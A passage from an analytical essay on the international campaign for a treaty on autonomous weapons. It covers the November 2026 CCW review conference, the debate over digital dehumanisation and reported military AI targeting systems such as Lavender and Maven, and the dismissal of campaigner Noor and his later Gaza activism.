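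These majorities did not lead to negotiations. The 2024 resolution arranged two days of informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) complained that a few heavily armed states had narrowed the resolution's scope, even though none of them had a veto. The 2025 text provided for no more consultations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that it asked the parties to the CCW to finish their own work "with a view to future negotiation".

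So the sponsors took the subject to a forum where no state has a veto, then used it largely to encourage the CCW, where every state has one. They seem to have wanted as many votes as possible, including those of governments that would oppose a rival to the CCW. A majority vote removes the legal obstacle to negotiations, but the majority still has to be willing to go ahead without the states that object. I think this is the main thing Noor's argument leaves out.

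### The review conference of November 2026

Two weeks after the 2023 vote in New York, the CCW gave its expert group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 states said that the resulting draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later 76 did, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority, according to Human Rights Watch.

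The campaign now hoped to start treaty negotiations through the CCW, the forum that Noor had given up on. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* said that states "must mandate negotiations" at the CCW's review conference that November.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed this. They had wide support. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

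Løvold, who favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, 16 November. The proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them. The text now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".

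During Friday night the states that wanted a treaty gave up the protocol in stages. First they offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably take the form of a protocol, and then they dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

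The conference closed on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The campaign called the mandate "watered-down".

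Noor's March 2022 forecast of an alternative process has not come true so far. Four and a half years later, the General Assembly has produced only resolutions, a report and consultations. The campaign's 98 states are about half of the Assembly's membership, and since abstentions do not count, they could probably pass a resolution opening negotiations. In 2016, 123 votes were enough to start the talks on banning nuclear weapons. But a government can support a treaty in Geneva and still be unwilling to negotiate one without the United States and Russia.

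His verdict on the CCW has held up better, although "impossible" was too strong. The parties asked for "possible measures" in 2021, for elements of an instrument in 2023, and for an instrument, with a date, in 2026. The expert group also adopted a substantial text by consensus. But the opponents conceded nothing on binding rules, the point he cared about most, and they can refuse again in 2028. They also used the methods he had described in 2022, including the blocked agenda and the closed session after midnight.

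The states that wanted a treaty also behaved much as they had in 2022. In 2026 they spent the last night making concessions and then accepted the result. When the 2006 review conference failed, by contrast, Norway announced a separate process before the delegates had gone home.

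## Digital dehumanisation, AI targeting and Noor's dismissal

In November 2026 states left open whether their new instrument would prohibit weapons that target people. Noor and the campaign wanted that prohibition largely because of what the campaign calls digital dehumanisation, which means treating people as data for machines to process and act on, in the worst case by killing them.

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), published while Noor worked there, applies the term "digital dehumanisation" to any process that turns people into data and uses the data in ways that harm them. This would include a benefits office stopping someone's payments because a program has flagged them. The campaign accepts in the same report that automated decisions about people are "not always problematic", so its case against weapons has to depend on what the machine is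 deciding.

Suppose an army sets a weapon to attack anyone carrying a rifle within a certain area. A camera records shapes and movements, software calculates how closely they match the profile, and the weapon fires if the match is close enough, without anyone having looked at the person. A shepherd guarding a flock with a rifle, or a soldier about to surrender, may match as closely as a fighter. Stop Killer Robots says that people would be "processed" by such weapons rather than seen.

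Better sensors might make the mistakes rarer, but the campaign would still object to a machine that killed only enemy fighters. Noor told RSIL that letting machines kill people on the basis of their "biodata", without human control, degrades human dignity. But artillery crews don't see the people they kill either, and may know only their coordinates. The campaign could reasonably answer that somebody chose those coordinates and can be asked why, but somebody also chooses the target profile and the area for an autonomous weapon. The dignity argument therefore seems much stronger against a machine that searches a city for a week than against one that covers a trench for ten minutes, although the proposed ban would treat them alike.

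### Does Noor's reply to Heyns count against all machines?

RSIL raised with Noor Christof Heyns's point that robots feel no revenge or prejudice. Noor replied that people could program a robot to kill everyone of a certain ethnicity. Heyns had already partly allowed for this, saying that robots would not intentionally cause civilians suffering "unless specifically programmed to do so".

Taken alone, Noor's example is an argument against only some target profiles. A treaty could forbid profiles that use ethnicity and still allow one that identifies a person firing a mortar. Such a treaty would add little to international humanitarian law, which already forbids killing civilians for their ethnicity with any weapon.

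Noor also said that autonomous weapons would let human shortcomings "manifest in exponentially greater ways", and this does count against the machines themselves. A massacre usually needs many willing participants, some of whom may refuse or talk about it afterwards. With enough machines, a few people could carry one out. The same hardware could run an acceptable profile one day and a murderous one the next, and inspectors can count weapons far more easily than they can check the software on them. This is a better reason to ban the whole class of weapons than the example Noor gave.

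Prejudice can also get into a profile unintentionally. No sensor detects whether someone is a fighter, so the software has to rely on signs such as clothing, movement, location, sex or apparent age. If an army's profile treats young men near a certain road as fighters, the machine will kill young men there who aren't fighters, even though it has no prejudice of its own. The risk is smaller for a profile based on what someone is doing, such as firing a mortar.

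### How Lavender reportedly works

Lavender, a program used by the Israeli military in Gaza, selects people as targets but does not carry out the attacks. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024 in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. He told Democracy Now! that the military had used it to list as many as 37,000 Palestinians as targets, with little human oversight.

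Israel collects large amounts of surveillance data on the 2.3 million people of Gaza. According to The Conversation, Lavender uses such data to estimate statistically who is a Hamas operative. Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, says Lavender appears to rely on machine learning, with an algorithm developing the criteria. This goes further than the weapons Noor described to RSIL, whose target profiles are written in advance by people. A second program, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people on Lavender's list so the military can attack them at home. It apparently relies on mobile phone locations, which Human Rights Watch considers too inaccurate for military decisions, especially with so much of Gaza's phone network damaged.

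Israeli intelligence officials put Lavender's error rate at around 10 per cent, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. If that held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The same article says that in the first weeks of the war the military accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

Another program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), generated up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts had found around 50 a year, according to the Belgian peace research institute GRIP (2025).

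Much of this comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. The Israeli military disputes it and says its analysts check each target themselves. In *Expedient or Reckless*, Elliott (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts, which differ mainly over how carefully people reviewed the software's output.

But even on the journalists' account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. It recommends a person as a target, an officer approves the strike, and a crew carries it out, so people intervene between the selection and the use of force, even if the approval is hasty. The definition therefore covers the Phalanx, which Noor was happy to allow, but not Lavender, which reportedly put tens of thousands of people on a list to be killed. The complaint of digital dehumanisation would apply to Lavender but hardly at all to the Phalanx.

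Before the reports on Lavender appeared, Noor told RSIL that AI had military advantages, for example in accuracy, tracking and reconnaissance, but he did not discuss software that recommends which people to kill.

### Should a treaty cover software like this?

Stop Killer Robots' language has hardened. In an early statement, *Use of robots for military purposes in Gaza*, it noted "with serious concern" reports of robot dogs and a target recommendation tool in Gaza, and added that they did not appear to be weaponised. In 2025 it told the UN that it was "horrified" by reports of decision-support systems suggesting human targets. It also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output.

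By February 2026 it was calling for military AI to be regulated by law. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, said that the use of unregulated military AI in Gaza and Ukraine "clearly shows the dangers". The Stop Killer Robots (2026) press release gives no examples from Ukraine. Minor wanted military AI to be "under the same legal scrutiny" as autonomous weapons, which could mean the same treaty or a separate one.

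The war in Iran began a few weeks later. The United States was reportedly using Maven, a system that helps soldiers identify and strike targets, though Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it was unclear exactly how. Peter Asaro, the campaign's vice chair, told the news agency AFP that the United States and Israel had probably used AI to find targets. He inferred this from the number of targets and an apparently very short planning phase, according to Malay Mail (2026). He asked how far people had really reviewed each target.

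In June more than a hundred organisations and individuals made the same point in a joint statement, and Spill names the campaign among the signatories. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), they said that AI had enabled American strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, and that having a "human in the loop" risked "rubber-stamping" the killing. That rate, about one target every minute and a half, doesn't show how long anyone spent on the reviews, because an army can prepare a target list months before a war.

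Human Rights Watch (2026) joined the campaign that month in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Brianna Rosen, a researcher on military AI, had told Responsible Statecraft that the debate had focused too long on banning killer robots, while armies were already using AI with people fully in the loop and still killing many civilians.

There are also good reasons to leave such software out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The officer who approves a strike is already legally responsible for it, so the accountability gap is smaller than with a machine that fires by itself. It would be hard to say which software the treaty covered, since almost any intelligence database helps someone choose targets. The United States, which already resists binding rules on autonomous weapons, would have another reason to refuse if the treaty restricted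 Maven.

It is also unclear how much of the harm the software caused. The June statement, as published by Amnesty International USA, blames AI for "more violent, dehumanizing, and destructive methods of warfare". GRIP is more cautious about Gaza. It thinks the destruction might have been the same without AI, and that nobody can know. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that such tools could make targeting more precise, but that Israel seems to have used them more for speed. On that view, the fault lies in the orders and in how many civilian deaths the military was prepared to accept, and a ban on the software would not change either.

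These arguments support separate rules better than no rules. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would give armies a reason to keep an officer who approves whatever the software suggests, since that approval alone would take the system outside the treaty. Rules for decision-support systems could require somebody to check each person on the list against evidence from outside the software, and to record the check. So far states have mostly discussed the two subjects in separate meetings. They discussed military AI at the UN in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the summits before A Coruña, in The Hague and Seoul, produced no binding rules.

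### The dismissal

Noor was in New York lobbying for Austria's resolution in the week after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. On 13 October he learned that Israel had cut off food, water, gas and electricity to Gaza. The next day he posted a video on his personal Twitter account. He told Jaay that he had stood outside the UN and called on people to speak out against "ethnic cleansing, occupation and apartheid".

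He also sent the post by WhatsApp to what he described as a limited number of friends and colleagues. They included diplomats he had met through his job. According to Poulson, the main point of contention was probably Noor's use of the group he had created for the campaign's event in Costa Rica, which was named "Digital Dehumanization".

The campaign's coordinator, Richard Moyes, raised the messages with Noor on 18 October. On 27 October Noor received notice that his employment would end on 31 January 2024. The reason, as he quotes it, was "undertaking personal communications to key organisational stakeholders on a sensitive political issue". On 30 October Moyes told the coalition's members that Noor had left the staff. Noor wrote to them that evening to say he had not resigned.

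Noor called his dismissal retaliation for condemning Israel's attacks, and said that the campaign's code of conduct protected staff's right to express political views. He also asked for an investigation into whether the campaign's relationship with Austria had played a part. Austria was sponsoring the resolution the campaign wanted, and on the day he received notice it voted against a General Assembly call for a ceasefire in Gaza. Austria had also given money to Article 36, the organisation Moyes led. The campaign publicly denied dismissing anyone over their opinions about Israel and Palestine. One of its affiliates defended the decision on the members' mailing list, implying that Noor had misused his employer's contacts.

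The two accounts differ less than they seem to. An employer can object to a lobbyist sending personal appeals to the diplomats he is paid to persuade, whatever their subject. But the notice did mention the subject of Noor's appeals, and it is impossible to tell whether the campaign would have dismissed him over a less divisive one. The evidence for the suspicion about Austria is circumstantial, and Moyes had raised the matter nine days before Austria's vote.

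Nearly everything public about the dispute comes from Poulson, who relied largely on Noor's documents. Poulson disclosed that his own organisation, Tech Inquiry, had been a member of the campaign. Members of the steering committee would not comment to him. Noor published his grounds of appeal on 8 November 2023 and gave the committee 27 exhibits, but neither side appears to have published the outcome.

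### Noor's work since 2023

Noor's public work since then has been about Gaza and does not seem to have included autonomous weapons. By May 2024 he was co-director of the human rights group Civilian Agenda. That month he called for a one-day global strike over Israel's assault on Rafah, asking people to stay away from work and buy nothing on 10 May. In *Why I’ve called for a global strike for Gaza* (openDemocracy, 2024), he wrote that the appeal had received over two million views within a day.

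He later founded Protect Palestine, which campaigns for military intervention against Israel. The group's paper *The Case for a Military Intervention to Stop the Gaza Genocide* (2025) calls on willing states to break the siege of Gaza, enforce a no-fly zone and stop arms reaching Israeli ports. Its reasoning resembles Noor's case against the CCW. It argues that because the United States can veto any action in the Security Council, states should turn to the General Assembly or act without a UN mandate. The legal argument is much weaker here, though. States can negotiate a treaty wherever they like, but the UN Charter generally forbids them to use force without the Council's approval except in self-defence. The paper relies on the "responsibility to protect", but when states endorsed that doctrine in 2005, they agreed that collective military action under it would go through the Security Council.

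Noor's June 2024 post supporting Hezbollah, the subject of the misconduct case, received more than 750,000 views. The tribunal called its decision to clear him "finely balanced", according to Rose. It read the post as support for Hezbollah itself, which Noor had denied, but did not find it seriously offensive during a public debate about the war. Noor told the tribunal that he no longer thought military action by Hezbollah or anyone else was the answer and wanted an end to violence "on all sides". In November 2026, Rose still described Protect Palestine as advocating military intervention.
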